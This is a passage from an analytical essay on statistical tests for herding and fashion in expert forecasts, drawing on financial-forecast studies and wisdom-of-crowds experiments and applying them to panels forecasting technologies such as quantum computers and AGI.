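Clements relies on the coefficient *b*₁ + *b*₂ − 1 to decide whether forecasters herd or anti-herd, because noise leaves it at zero. It differed significantly from zero for only 13% to 20% of forecasters, and Clements concludes that the case for herding or anti-herding is far from compelling. But this coefficient can miss herding. Suppose an expert always moves 30% of the way from her earlier forecast to the consensus. Then *b*₁ is 0.7 and *b*₂ is 0.3, so the coefficient is zero even though she herds every time. Clements's results are therefore good evidence that the other tests cannot establish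 herding, but much weaker evidence that nobody herded.

The same problem may explain why published findings swung from herding to anti-herding. Clements lists twenty earlier studies of economic and business forecasters. All five from 2001 to 2003 reported some kind of herding, while all seven from 2010 to 2013 reported anti-herding. At least two of those seven used the test from Bernhardt and colleagues, and noise pushes that test's results towards anti-herding. A change of method is a more likely cause of the swing than a reversal in how forecasters behave.

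### Thirty years of currency forecasts

In the European Central Bank working paper *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt applied these tests to forecasts of nine currencies against the US dollar. Their data run from as early as the mid-1990s to the end of 2024, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters for most currencies. The revision test suggested herding in 86% of cases when they used the current consensus, but in only 44% when they used a lagged one.

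Much of the apparent herding therefore depends on assuming that forecasters knew a figure they probably had not seen. The drop is not an exact measure of how much, because the lagged consensus was at least three months older than the forecasts it was compared with. That is a long time in currency markets, so a forecaster who followed more recent opinion might not appear to follow the old consensus. When Allayioti and Garratt averaged the slopes across forecasters, the revision test gave strong evidence of herding whichever consensus they used.

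By contrast, their other tests found more anti-herding than herding. The error test found neither in 51% of cases, and most of the remaining results pointed to anti-herding. *S* was above 0.5 for about 77% of forecasters. Adding measures of market volatility, policy uncertainty and geopolitical risk barely changed the results.

Allayioti and Garratt follow Clements in attributing the herding in the revision test mainly to noise and timing. They treat the error test as more robust and suggest that currency strategists may deliberately differ from the consensus to attract clients. But Clements's criticism also applies to the error test, since noise alone would produce apparent anti-herding. The forecasts were probably noisy, since at ranges of one to six months, more than 90% of forecasters of every currency were less accurate than a simple forecast of no change. The results are compatible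 with deliberate anti-herding, but they could also have arisen without any forecaster looking at the consensus.

Some studies of stock analysts do find herding. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that share prices reacted more strongly when a revised recommendation moved away from the consensus than when it moved closer, which suggests that investors expect analysts to herd and pay more attention to those who don't. *Do financial analysts herd?* finds strong evidence of an incentive to herd, based on how the spread of earnings forecasts changes with the number of forecasters. Gualdi and De Martino cite another study of earnings forecasts in which about 75% of analysts herded and 10% anti-herded.

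The result for recommendations need not conflict with anti-herding in earnings forecasts. A recommendation is coarser than a numerical forecast and reveals less of the evidence behind it, so copying is more likely. The studies of earnings forecasts are harder to reconcile with one another. A finding from any one test is tentative until a test with different weaknesses supports it.

### What a technology panel would need

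To run these tests, the organisers of a technology panel would need to track each forecaster across rounds, by name or private code. They would also need the date of each forecast, the consensus the expert could see at the time, and questions that have since been resolved. A published median from each year's survey is not enough, because it doesn't show which experts changed their forecasts or what they knew.

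Naujoks and colleagues show how to reconstruct the visible consensus from dated forecasts. For each analyst, they averaged the latest forecasts that other analysts had published in the previous 90 days, excluding any from the same day. A technology panel might need a longer period, since experts publish less often. Better still, organisers could record which forecasts each expert saw before answering. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, a study of earnings forecasts, used this kind of record.

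The panel would also need about 285 independent resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting an *S* as large as the German 0.583. A panel of 26 experts could produce that many by answering eleven questions each, but their forecasts would not be independent. According to Naujoks and colleagues, shared shocks normally make *S* more precise than the standard formula implies, because their effects cancel. They cancel only if each question has forecasts on both sides of the earlier consensus. If news has just moved all 26 experts to the same side, a single shock can decide whether they all overshoot, and their 26 forecasts provide little more information than one. Adding questions about different technologies would help more than adding experts.

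Many technology surveys ask for the probability that something will happen, and *S* does not work for such answers. If an event has a 10% chance and an expert honestly says so, her forecast will exceed the outcome 90% of the time, because the outcome counts as zero when the event doesn't happen. The error test still works. Suppose experts say 30% when the consensus is 20%. If they are honest and well calibrated, such events should happen 30% of the time. A rate of 40% would suggest that they had moved their answers towards the consensus, and a rate of 25% that they had moved them away.

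Questions about arrival dates also distort *S* if the analyst scores only the technologies that have already arrived. That sample has too many early arrivals, so the forecasts look too late. This acts like a shared shock and pushes *S* towards 0.5. Asking for a quantity on a fixed date, such as the error rate of the best quantum computer at the end of 2028, avoids the problem because the question will have an answer whether progress is fast or slow.

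Organisers could also measure some of the noise by asking the same question twice, a few weeks apart, when there has been no news. Half the variance of the difference between the two answers estimates *V*. If *V* is 4 and the total variance of the experts' distances from the earlier consensus is 16, slips alone should produce a slope of −0.25 in the error test. A slope of −0.6 would need another explanation, but not necessarily deliberate anti-herding, because asking twice reveals careless slips but not lasting differences between the experts' models.

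### Using short-range questions for long-range forecasts

Nobody can calculate *S* for forecasts of AGI or a code-breaking quantum computer while the outcome is unknown. A panel can instead test the same experts on questions that will resolve in a year or two, such as next year's battery prices or AI test scores. This assumes that each expert herds or anti-herds to a similar degree on short-range and long-range questions.

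Experts who give honest short-range forecasts may not give honest long-range ones. An expert who forecasts next year's battery price will soon have to face the result, which gives her a reason to be accurate. When the outcome is decades away, the pressures to conform or to stand out may be stronger, so she could shift her forecast towards the consensus or away from it.

The financial evidence is mixed on whether anti-herding increases with the forecast horizon. In Allayioti and Garratt's error test, the share of currency forecasters who appeared to anti-herd rose from about a third at one month to more than half at three months and about 60% at six. Among the German analysts, however, *S* hardly depended on the time left before the earnings announcement. It was 0.584 in the last three months and 0.573 when more than nine months remained. None of these forecasts were for more than about two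 years ahead, so even the steadier German result is weak evidence about forecasts for twenty years ahead.

A panel could test part of the assumption by asking the same experts about outcomes one, two and five years away. If *S* were similar at all three ranges, it would be more reasonable to expect the same tendency in longer forecasts. If *S* rose or fell steadily with range, the one-year figure would be a poor guide to longer forecasts.

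The short-range questions should also cover quantities that the long-range forecast depends on. A quantum specialist could forecast error rates and machine sizes for each of the next five years and explain how her arrival date follows from them. Suppose those answers imply 2041, the consensus is 2033 and she announces 2035. She may have a good reason for the difference, such as a breakthrough she expects after the fifth year. If she can't give one, her answers suggest that she has herded towards the consensus, and the organisers can find this out long before anyone builds the machine.

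## Testing whether a popular view is later reversed

*S* and the error test need outcomes, so they can't be applied to a machine that hasn't been built. But when an expert forecasts the same event several times, the revisions can reveal some mistakes long before the event. If forecasts tend to fall back after a view has been popular, and no bad news explains the fall, fashion is one possible cause. To recognise such a fall, an analyst first needs to know how an honest expert's forecasts should change over time.

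### Why a probability should not move predictably

As in the example of the engineer's reactor tests, someone who uses evidence well expects her next revision to be zero on average. Her probability today must therefore equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expects to say 60% after a good test result and 20% after a bad one, and thinks a good result is 75% likely, she should say 50% today.

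The direction of a revision can still be predictable. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) imagines someone in a boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, she thinks it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so she puts her chance of dying at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. She therefore has an 80% chance of seeing no sign and raising her estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing the sign and lowering it to zero. The rise is four times as likely as the fall but a quarter of the size, so the expected change is zero.

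This also limits how far a forecaster can expect her probability to rise. She should never think there is more than a 1/*x* chance that it will later be *x* times as high. If she were at 5% and thought she had a 60% chance of reaching 10%, her future probabilities would average at least 6%, so she should already be at 6% or higher. Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% in 2021, and soon more than doubled it. He was unsure whether new evidence justified the change or his first number had been wrong.

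Repeated swings are harder to justify than a single one. A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay worked out that a rational forecaster who gives an event a 20% probability has at most a two-thirds chance of reaching 30%, and from there at most a seven-eighths chance of returning to 20%. The chance of one round trip is therefore at most 58%, and the chance of ten in a row is less than half a percent.

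Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether forecasters' past revisions help predict their next ones. They should not if each forecast already uses everything in the forecaster's earlier forecasts. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation between revisions. Forecasts that had risen tended to rise again, as they would if forecasters took in news too slowly. As *Are published oil price forecasts efficient?* points out, forecasters can run this test on themselves before they know the outcome. This makes it useful for forecasts about distant technologies.

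A fashion cycle should produce forecast revisions in one direction while a view spreads and in the opposite direction some time later. An analyst who compares only consecutive revisions could therefore detect the spread but miss the reversal.

### Why a median arrival year is different

The principle holds for the probability that a machine will exist by a fixed date, but a median arrival year can drift in a predictable direction even if the forecaster makes no mistake. Suppose that at the end of 2026 an expert thinks a machine has a 5% chance of arriving in 2027, and the same chance in every later year if it has not arrived by then. A year later, her forecasts will be:

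| Forecast | End of 2026 | If the machine arrives in 2027 (5% chance) | If it does not (95% chance) | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival by 2040 | 51.2% | 100% | 48.7% | None |
| Mean arrival year | 2046 | 2027 | 2047 | None |
| Median arrival year | 2040 | 2027 | 2041 | 0.3 years later |

Until the machine arrives, her median forecast moves one year later every year. She has never changed her mind about the machine's chances, though critics could complain that she always puts it 14 years away. Her mean forecast does follow the principle, but it is undefined if she thinks the machine might never arrive.

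The principle does not apply to the quantum survey's main question either, because the deadline is always ten years after the survey, so each year's question is about a different event. This expert would answer 40% every year until the machine arrived. If her answer rose, she would have changed her mind, but even a predictable rise would not violate the principle.

Even a fixed-date probability can seem to drift if the analyst studies only technologies that have not arrived. In the example, the expert's probability of arrival by 2040 will very probably fall by 2.6 points in the first year. The small chance that the machine arrives and the probability jumps to 100% balances this fall, but an analyst who leaves out the machines that arrived will miss those jumps. She may conclude that experts were too optimistic and repeatedly had to lower their forecasts.

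Leaving out technologies that have already arrived can make ordinary updating look like the reversal of a popular view. Suppose experts are forecasting whether a technology will arrive within five years. If it hasn't arrived after one year, an expert who gives it a 5% chance each year should lower her probability that it will arrive by the deadline by about 4 percentage points, and one who gives it a 10% chance each year should lower hers by nearly 7. Forecasts will therefore fall fastest for technologies that most experts expected soon, even if nobody follows fashion. The analyst should include technologies that did arrive and treat each year without an arrival as evidence against arrival by the deadline.

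### Whether revisions go too far

When outcomes are available, an analyst can check whether revisions were the right size. The usual method comes from the economists Coibion and Gorodnichenko. If *F*₁ and *F*₂ are successive forecasts of the same quantity and *A* is the outcome, they estimate:

*A* − *F*₂ = *b*₀ + *b*₁(*F*₂ − *F*₁) + error

If revisions are the right size, they do not help predict the remaining error, and *b*₁ is zero. A positive *b*₁ indicates under-reaction, and a negative one over-reaction. Suppose experts raise their forecast for the best test battery from 1,000 charging cycles to 1,100. If *b*₀ is zero, the battery will last 1,150 cycles on average when *b*₁ is 0.5, and 1,050 when *b*₁ is −0.5.

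*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 finding by Coibion and Gorodnichenko that consensus forecasts of inflation and other economic variables under-reacted. Coibion and Gorodnichenko attributed this to information spreading slowly among forecasters who each reasoned correctly. Bordalo and colleagues then applied the same regression to 22 series of forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Blue Chip survey of financial institutions. The consensus again under-reacted in most series, but individual forecasters typically over-reacted.

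Both results can hold in the same data because each forecaster sees only part of the evidence. Suppose a large panel starts with a forecast of 1,000 cycles, which has a typical error of 100. Each expert then runs her own test, which also has a typical error of 100, and should move halfway from 1,000 to her test result. Instead, each moves three quarters of the way, which is 50% too far. (On average, Bordalo and colleagues estimate about that much over-reaction.)

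If the true figure is 1,100, the test results average 1,100 and the consensus rises to 1,075. It has moved 75 cycles, which is 25 too few, so its *b*₁ is +1/3. An individual expert whose own test showed 1,200 will forecast 1,150, but the true figure after such a result averages 1,100. She has moved 150 cycles, which is 50 too many, so her *b*₁ is −1/3. She gives too much weight to her own test and none to her colleagues' tests. The consensus draws on all the tests, which together justify moving the full 100 cycles.

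If all the experts had read about the same test instead of running their own, they would all have made the same forecast, and the consensus would have over-reacted as much as each of them. The consensus may therefore be more prone to over-reaction in a small technical field, where everyone reads the same few papers, than among economists.

Over-reaction may also increase with the length of the forecast. Bordalo and colleagues cite studies in which analysts under-reacted when forecasting a company's earnings one year ahead but over-reacted, even in the consensus, when forecasting long-term earnings growth. In the currency forecasts that Allayioti and Garratt studied, the link between revisions and errors was statistically significant for one of nine currencies at one month, five at three months and all nine at six months. Most of the slopes indicated over-reaction. None of these studies tested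 forecasts nearly as long as a twenty-year technology forecast.

The result for individuals is less secure than the result for the consensus, because careless mistakes can look like over-reaction here too. According to *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020), even tiny mistakes will make a related test, which compares people's beliefs directly with outcomes, reject rational forecasters. Bordalo and colleagues checked whether measurement error could explain their findings and still concluded that individuals over-react. But the review *Forecasting* notes that the economist Fuhrer found that individuals under-react to news about inflation and smooth their responses.

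A single slope can also hide different responses to small and large news. In an international sample of company sales forecasts, *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) finds that small and moderate revisions did not go far enough, while large ones followed a different pattern.

A predictable error in past data does not prove that forecasters should have avoided it. Bordalo and colleagues found that consensus forecasts of interest rates were systematically too high, probably because rates fell for most of the period and forecasters adjusted only partly to the trend. A forecaster in 1995 did not know the decline would last for decades, so she could have given sensible odds every year and still been wrong in the same direction most of the time.

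### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin's test for too much movement needs only a series of probabilities. It compares movement (the sum of the squared changes in a probability *p*) with the fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*). The two should be equal on average. The test is published in Augenblick and Rabin (2021), *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, and their 2019 working paper of almost the same title gives a short proof.

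If a probability changes from *p* to *q*, the movement is (*q* − *p*)² and the fall in uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*). The movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). A rational forecaster at *p* expects *q* to equal *p* on average, so the expected difference is zero. The difference is positive when a probability moves towards 50% from either side, so a persistent excess of movement means forecasts tend to drift back towards 50%.

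Suppose an expert gives the probabilities 0.30, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.65 in four surveys:

| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.0900 | −0.0300 |
| 0.60 to 0.35 | 0.0625 | 0.0125 |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.0900 | 0 |
| Total | 0.2425 | −0.0175 |

She has changed her mind a good deal and is slightly less certain than when she began, since her uncertainty rose by 0.0175. A perfectly rational expert could produce this path by luck, so it doesn't show that she is following fashion or over-reacting. Such an expert's forecast could have a 50% chance of rising from 0.30 to 0.60, if the alternative was a result that ruled the technology out. It could then have a 62% chance of falling to 0.35, if the alternative was a result that settled the matter in the technology's favour, and from there a 54% chance of rising to 0.65. Multiplying these gives a 17% chance of the whole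 path.

An analyst needs much more movement than this to conclude with any confidence that a single forecaster is not rational. Under the formula in the working paper, a rational forecaster who starts at 0.30 and eventually learns the answer has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.5. This expert's total would be 0.365 if the technology arrived and 0.665 if it didn't. An analyst who picked her out of a large panel because her answers looked erratic would have even less reason to conclude that she is not rational.

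The test becomes useful with many forecasters. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 volunteers gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement in the forecasts was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin consider it implausible that careless answers explain the whole excess, because a forecaster near 50% would typically have to err by 13 percentage points. The tendency also persisted within individuals. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. The organisers paid the volunteers for taking part but not for accuracy, so experts with more at stake might do better.

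Noise would be a greater problem in a technology panel, because uncertainty falls so slowly. Suppose experts start at 50% on a question that will resolve in twenty years. Their uncertainty starts at 0.25, so it falls by 0.0125 a year on average. If each answer includes a random error of 5 points, the errors add 0.005 of movement a year, and the experts will appear to move 40% too much. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin also recommend applying the test only to data with a total movement of at least 3. At 0.0125 a year, that would take 240 reasonably independent yearly revisions.

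Applying the test to mean arrival years doesn't avoid these problems. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how much a rational forecaster can move it, but a date has no such limit. An expert's mean year could swing between 2035 and 2045 many times without any mistake if, before each swing, there was a small chance of news that would have moved it by centuries instead. Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected squared movement of a mean equals the expected fall in the variance of the forecaster's beliefs. To test dates, a panel therefore also has to ask experts how uncertain they are.

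Excess movement also doesn't identify its cause, since fashion, over-reaction and forgetting old evidence can all produce it. The test misses some fashions completely, because a move away from exactly 50% never counts as excess, however foolish it is. Still, it is often more powerful than looking for a correlation between neighbouring revisions. In simulations of 100 series from people who gave each new signal about 20% too much weight, the movement test detected the mistake 62% of the time, compared with 14% for the correlation test. Augenblick and Rabin expect the correlation test to do better when people over-react and then correct themselves in the next period.

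### A direct test for fashion

None of these tests uses the popularity of a view, which is what separates fashion from other kinds of predictable revision. An analyst can add it to a regression of revisions on evidence. The design combines existing methods and is a proposal, not an established test. For each expert and each technology, she would estimate:

revision = *a* + *b* × new evidence + *c* × earlier evidence + *f* × earlier popularity + error

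The revision is the change in the expert's probability that a defined event will happen by a fixed date. New evidence is the change that the latest news justifies, in percentage points, so *b* should be 1 if she responds correctly. Earlier popularity is the share of other experts who, in a previous survey, held the early view that the event was more likely than not.

A negative *f* indicates reversal. Suppose *f* is −0.2 and two technologies have the same evidence. If 80% of experts held the early view of one and 50% held that of the other, the first technology's probability should later fall by 6 percentage points more. A fashion cycle also requires the view to spread because it is popular, so the same regression with a shorter lag should give a positive *f*.

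#### Measuring evidence and popularity without hindsight

Hindsight would bias the measure of evidence. Once a field has abandoned a view, the results that supported it look weak, and an analyst who rates them then will conclude that the field was following fashion. She should have scientists from a neighbouring field, who have not seen the panel's forecasts, rate the evidence before the next survey. They could still share the panel's enthusiasm, so she should also record measurable results, such as error rates and prices, and compare them with the panel's predictions.

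Another way is to ask experts in advance how they would respond to new evidence. Carlsmith describes someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% if a future model turns out to be alarmingly capable and 10% if it doesn't. She thinks the capable model is 80% likely, so her overall estimate is 18%. Then the model appears, and she raises her estimate to 50%. By her own earlier judgement, the news justified a rise of only 2 points, to 20%, which leaves 30 points unexplained. Her colleagues' alarm may have influenced her. Carlsmith's explanation is that people often fail to imagine a future event properly until they see it, in which case the new estimate could be better.

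Popularity is easier to measure. As in the herding tests, the analyst should leave out the expert's own answer and measure popularity in a survey before the one where the revision starts, so that random errors don't look like a reversal. She should also compare popularity only with its level in earlier surveys, because an average over the whole record would include later surveys that nobody had seen yet.

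The panel could also ask each expert to estimate what share of her colleagues hold the early view. An expert who wants to differ from the majority responds to what she believes the majority thinks, and she may be wrong about that.

#### Choosing the lag

Changing the timing of the consensus roughly halved the apparent herding in the currency forecasts, so an analyst who can choose the lag freely can pick one that gives the result she wants. If she tests eight lags, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, she has about a 34% chance of getting at least one, assuming the tests are independent. She should write down the lag before she sees the revisions, and base it on how the experts learn about one another's views. If a field publishes its survey every January and experts answer the next one in November, the shortest sensible lag is one survey. If a reversal requires researchers to retrain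 or find new funding, the lag might be three or four surveys.

When nobody knows how long a popular view takes to be reversed, a researcher could use half of the technologies to choose the lag and the other half to test it. Closely related technologies should not be split between the halves, since two kinds of battery, for example, may rise and fall in popularity for the same reason.

#### Separating over-reaction

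The term for earlier evidence allows for over-reaction, which should reverse in proportion to the news rather than to popularity. If experts respond 50% too strongly and correct themselves at the next survey, *b* will be 1.5 and *c* will be −0.5. Any remaining effect of popularity will appear in *f*.

Including evidence from only one earlier period may not be enough, because over-reaction can develop slowly. *Inflation -- who cares?* (2021) describes a test by Angeletos and colleagues, who found that expectations under-react to news at first and overshoot later. In the paper's own model of people who pay little attention to inflation, the forecast error changes sign after five or six periods. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) finds that the consensus forecast of US output starts to over-react twelve quarters after news about the oil supply. A technology forecast that behaved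 like this would rise for years after a breakthrough and then fall, even without any fashion. The regression therefore needs a term for the evidence in every period back to the survey that measures popularity, and preferably for earlier periods too.

Views that became popular on modest news are the most useful cases, but they might reverse even without a fashion cycle, because people tend to overreact to weak signals. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* finds this tendency in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. The analyst should therefore estimate separate coefficients for weak and strong evidence, and rely most on comparisons between technologies whose news was equally weak but whose popularity differed.

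A negative *f* would not show why the experts revised downwards after the view had been popular. Some may have been following fashion, leaving the view because it had become common. Others may have realised that many of its supporters were copying one another and sensibly given their agreement less weight.

### How two lags can produce a cycle

A simple equation shows how growing popularity and a delayed reaction can combine to make a wave. Let *x* be the share of experts who hold the early view, measured in percentage points above or below its usual level. Suppose that in each survey:

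*x* now = 1.2 × (*x* one survey ago) − 0.6 × (*x* two surveys ago) + new shock

The same equation can be written as a rule for the change in *x*. At each survey, *x* changes by 60% of its previous change, as it would if experts were joining a trend, and also moves back by 40% of its distance from the usual level. If a single shock raises support by 10 points and nothing else happens, *x* follows this path:

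| Survey | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 10.0 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 2.9 | −1.6 | −3.6 | −3.4 | −1.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Support peaks at survey 1, reaches its lowest point at survey 5 and peaks again at survey 10. The exact length of the cycle is 360° divided by the angle whose cosine is 1.2/(2√0.6), or about 9.2 surveys. The second peak is only a tenth as high as the first, so the cycle would soon disappear without new shocks.

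When the first coefficient is 1.2, two lags produce a cycle only if the second coefficient is below −0.36. If it were −0.3, support would rise after the shock and then sink back to its usual level without dropping below it.

Coefficients like 1.2 and −0.6 indicate a cycle but don't identify its cause. Similar coefficients could come from Slutsky's sums of random numbers, or from experts who take in evidence slowly and then overshoot. The equation can describe the shape and length of a wave, but it contains no measure of evidence. Only the regression with evidence and popularity can help explain the wave.

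### How much a short record can reveal

Even if each revision is unrelated to the one before, a short record will usually show some correlation by chance. With *n* observations, the typical size of this chance correlation is about 1/√*n*, and a result has to be about 1.96 times that size to be significant at the 5% level. Ten years of quarterly surveys provide 40 observations, so a correlation between about −0.31 and 0.31 can't be distinguished from zero at that level.

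Failing to find a reversal in such a record is weak evidence that none exists. If the true correlation were −0.3, the test would detect it only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 87 quarters (22 years) of data. If the true correlation were −0.1, the same detection rate would require nearly two centuries of data.

Annual surveys are much worse, because ten of them yield only nine revisions, which raises the threshold to about 0.65. Short records also make honest forecasters look slightly prone to reversing their views. An analyst measures each revision against the average of the same few revisions, so a high one raises the average and makes the others look low. With nine unrelated revisions, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.11.

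A slow wave is harder to detect than a fast one because it repeats fewer times in the same data. Forty quarterly surveys would cover about four waves of nine quarters, but only one wave of nine years. Even if the coefficients really were 1.2 and −0.6, an analyst with 40 observations could only narrow the wave's length to between about seven and twelve surveys. The history of a single technology often contains one rise and one fall, too few to show that the pattern repeats.

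As with *S*, adding technologies helps far more than adding experts. A panel that followed 20 technologies for ten years would have 200 yearly revisions of the average forecast, which would lower the threshold to about 0.14. It would then have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.2 between earlier popularity and later revisions, after allowing for evidence. A fashion of that size would be fairly weak, since popularity would explain only 4% of the remaining variation in revisions.

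That calculation assumes that expert opinion on each of the 20 technologies changes independently. If a fall in venture capital makes experts gloomier about all of them in the same year, the 20 revisions provide much less information than 20 independent ones would. Comparing technologies within each year removes a shock that affects them all equally, but it also removes any fashion for optimism about technology in general.

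## Comparing forecasts made with and without sight of other forecasts

An analyst who studies past revisions may mistake the effect of news she missed for the effect of a view's popularity. An experimenter avoids this problem by randomly choosing which forecasters see other people's forecasts and which don't. News reaches both groups, so if their revisions differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from seeing the forecasts.

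Recording who looked at other forecasts is not enough to tell whether looking changed their own, because people choose when to look. Suppose engineers who have run no tests check what their colleagues think before answering, while those with good data don't. The engineers who looked will be closer to the consensus, but they might have been just as close without looking, since they had little reason to depart from what is publicly known.

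### What an ideal experiment would measure

In an ideal experiment, everyone first gives a private forecast. The experimenter then shows some of them, chosen at random, what others have said, and asks everyone to forecast again. The experimenter compares each person's two forecasts to measure how far they moved, and uses the people who saw nothing to estimate how much forecasts change just from answering twice. People who see one another's answers are no longer independent, so a group of forty who influence each other counts as one observation, and the experimenter needs many groups.

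She should score each person's forecasts and also the group's average, because one can improve without the other. They are linked by an identity:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's average + variance of the forecasts

Suppose three experts forecast that a machine will arrive in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and it arrives in 2045. Their average forecast is 2040, which is five years off and has a squared error of 25. The variance of the forecasts is 66.7, so the average squared error of the individual forecasts is 25 + 66.7 = 91.7. Now each expert sees the average and moves halfway towards it, giving 2035, 2040 and 2045. The average squared error of the individual forecasts falls to 41.7, even though the average forecast is still 2040 and nobody has learned anything about the machine.

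### Two experiments that seem to disagree

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) recruited 144 students in Zurich, in twelve groups of twelve. Each student answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss police had registered in 2006, and gave five successive estimates for each. Between estimates, students saw nothing for two of the questions, the group's average for two, and everyone's previous estimates for the other two. They earned money only for being close to the truth.

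When students saw other people's estimates, the variance within groups fell sharply, but the error of the group's average fell only slightly, and not by a statistically significant amount. These students also became more confident than those who saw no one else's estimates. The true value ended up closer to the edge of each group's range, so an observer had to include about one more student's estimate on each side to get a band that contained it.

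"Undermine" is a strong word for this result, because the groups' averages did not get worse and, by the identity, the typical individual's estimate must have improved. But the closer agreement would mislead anyone who judged a group's reliability by how closely its members agreed. A government that consulted one of these groups after five rounds would have seen a narrow range of confident answers whose average was about as wrong as at the start.

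*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found that seeing other people's estimates could make the average itself more accurate. The study put 1,040 people recruited online into networks of 40, and another 320 into control groups of the same size. Everyone estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats, and answered each question three times. In 13 decentralised networks, each person saw the average answer of four others before answering again, while people in the control groups saw no one else's answers. The next table gives the changes from the first answer to the third, in standard deviations of the first answers.

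| | Error of the group's average | Average error of individuals | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised networks | 0.70 to 0.62 | 0.99 to 0.76 | 0.96 to 0.55 |
| Control groups | 0.69 to 0.68 | 1.00 to 0.97 | 0.97 to 0.95 |

The group's average improved in 12 of the 13 decentralised networks, probably because people who started close to the truth changed their answers less. They changed less even after Becker and colleagues allowed for how far each person's answer had been from their neighbours' answers. Suppose four experts forecast that a machine will arrive in 2040, 2050, 2050 and 2060, and it arrives in 2040. If they all move halfway to the average, the average stays at 2050. If the first expert doesn't move and the others do, the average falls to about 2049.

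That benefit depends on the best-informed people being the least willing to change their forecasts. If specialists in a technology give way when outnumbered, as the best-informed participants did in March and Ziegelmeyer's experiment, seeing the group's forecasts could make its average less accurate.

Becker and colleagues also ran 13 centralised networks, in which 39 people saw only the answers of one central person. When that person's first answer was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, the average error fell from 0.56 to 0.32. When it was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. A field in which everyone reads the same prominent forecast may be closer to these centralised networks than to the decentralised ones.

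The two studies' results differ less than their titles suggest. In both, opinions converged and the error of the average fell, though only Becker and colleagues found a significant drop. The studies differed in group size and in what participants saw. Lorenz and colleagues also scored their groups by the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very large guesses, while Becker and colleagues used the ordinary mean.

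The results also depended on the questions. The true number of murders was 198, and the students' first guesses had a geometric mean of 174 but an ordinary mean of 838, because a few guesses were enormous. The ordinary mean shown to students was therefore usually far too high, which happened to pull low guesses up towards the truth. Lorenz and colleagues note that other questions might produce a different effect. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and concluded that network structure alone can't predict the outcome, which also depends on how the first estimates are distributed.

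Very late answers raise the mean of technology dates too, so showing experts the mean will tend to make their forecasts later. This helps only if most of their forecasts were too early. Showing the median avoids this effect.

### Earnings forecasts on Estimize

*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Zhi Da and Xing Huang, used data from Estimize, a website where analysts, students and others forecast companies' quarterly earnings. The site logged who had opened the page listing everyone's forecasts for a company, so Da and Huang could compare forecasts made with and without viewing that page. Their data covered 38,115 forecasts by 2,516 people from 2012 to 2015.

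People who had looked at other forecasts were about 0.7 cents a share more accurate than people who forecast the same earnings without looking. But Da and Huang estimate that the consensus was 3.8 cents less accurate when everyone had looked than when nobody had. That is a large difference, since the median error of the consensus was only about 3 cents.

These users had chosen whether to look, so Da and Huang ran an experiment with the site in 2015. For randomly chosen companies, randomly chosen users saw a page that hid the other Estimize forecasts but still showed the Wall Street analysts' consensus. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one that another user made at about the same time after seeing the full page.

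Individually, the blind forecasts were slightly less accurate, by 0.2 to 0.3 cents, and they varied more. But their average was closer to the actual earnings in 62 of 103 cases. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001, but a simple sign test gives about 0.02, which is the chance of a fair coin landing heads at least 62 times in 103 tosses. The evidence is still reasonably good, though much weaker than the published p-value suggests. The two groups were not perfectly random, because users could decide not to forecast after seeing the blind page, but they had similar experience and past accuracy.

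In a pilot with 13 companies, blind users could see the full page as soon as they had answered, and about half of them revised their forecasts within ten minutes. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and tied for one. Most of the wins were tiny. For Apple, the two averages missed by 7.44 and 7.45 cents. For the drug company Gilead, the revised average was better by 2.9 cents, which offset nearly all of the blind average's gains on other companies. Across the 13 companies, the typical error was almost the same with and without revision, so the pilot supports the claim that a blind consensus wins more often, but gives less support to the claim that it wins by much.

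Estimize adopted blind forecasting for all its users in November 2015. A user now has to submit a forecast before seeing other people's, and can then revise it. Afterwards, the site's consensus beat Wall Street's 64% of the time, up from 57% for the same companies before the experiment. Something else may have contributed to the improvement, since the site kept no comparison group.

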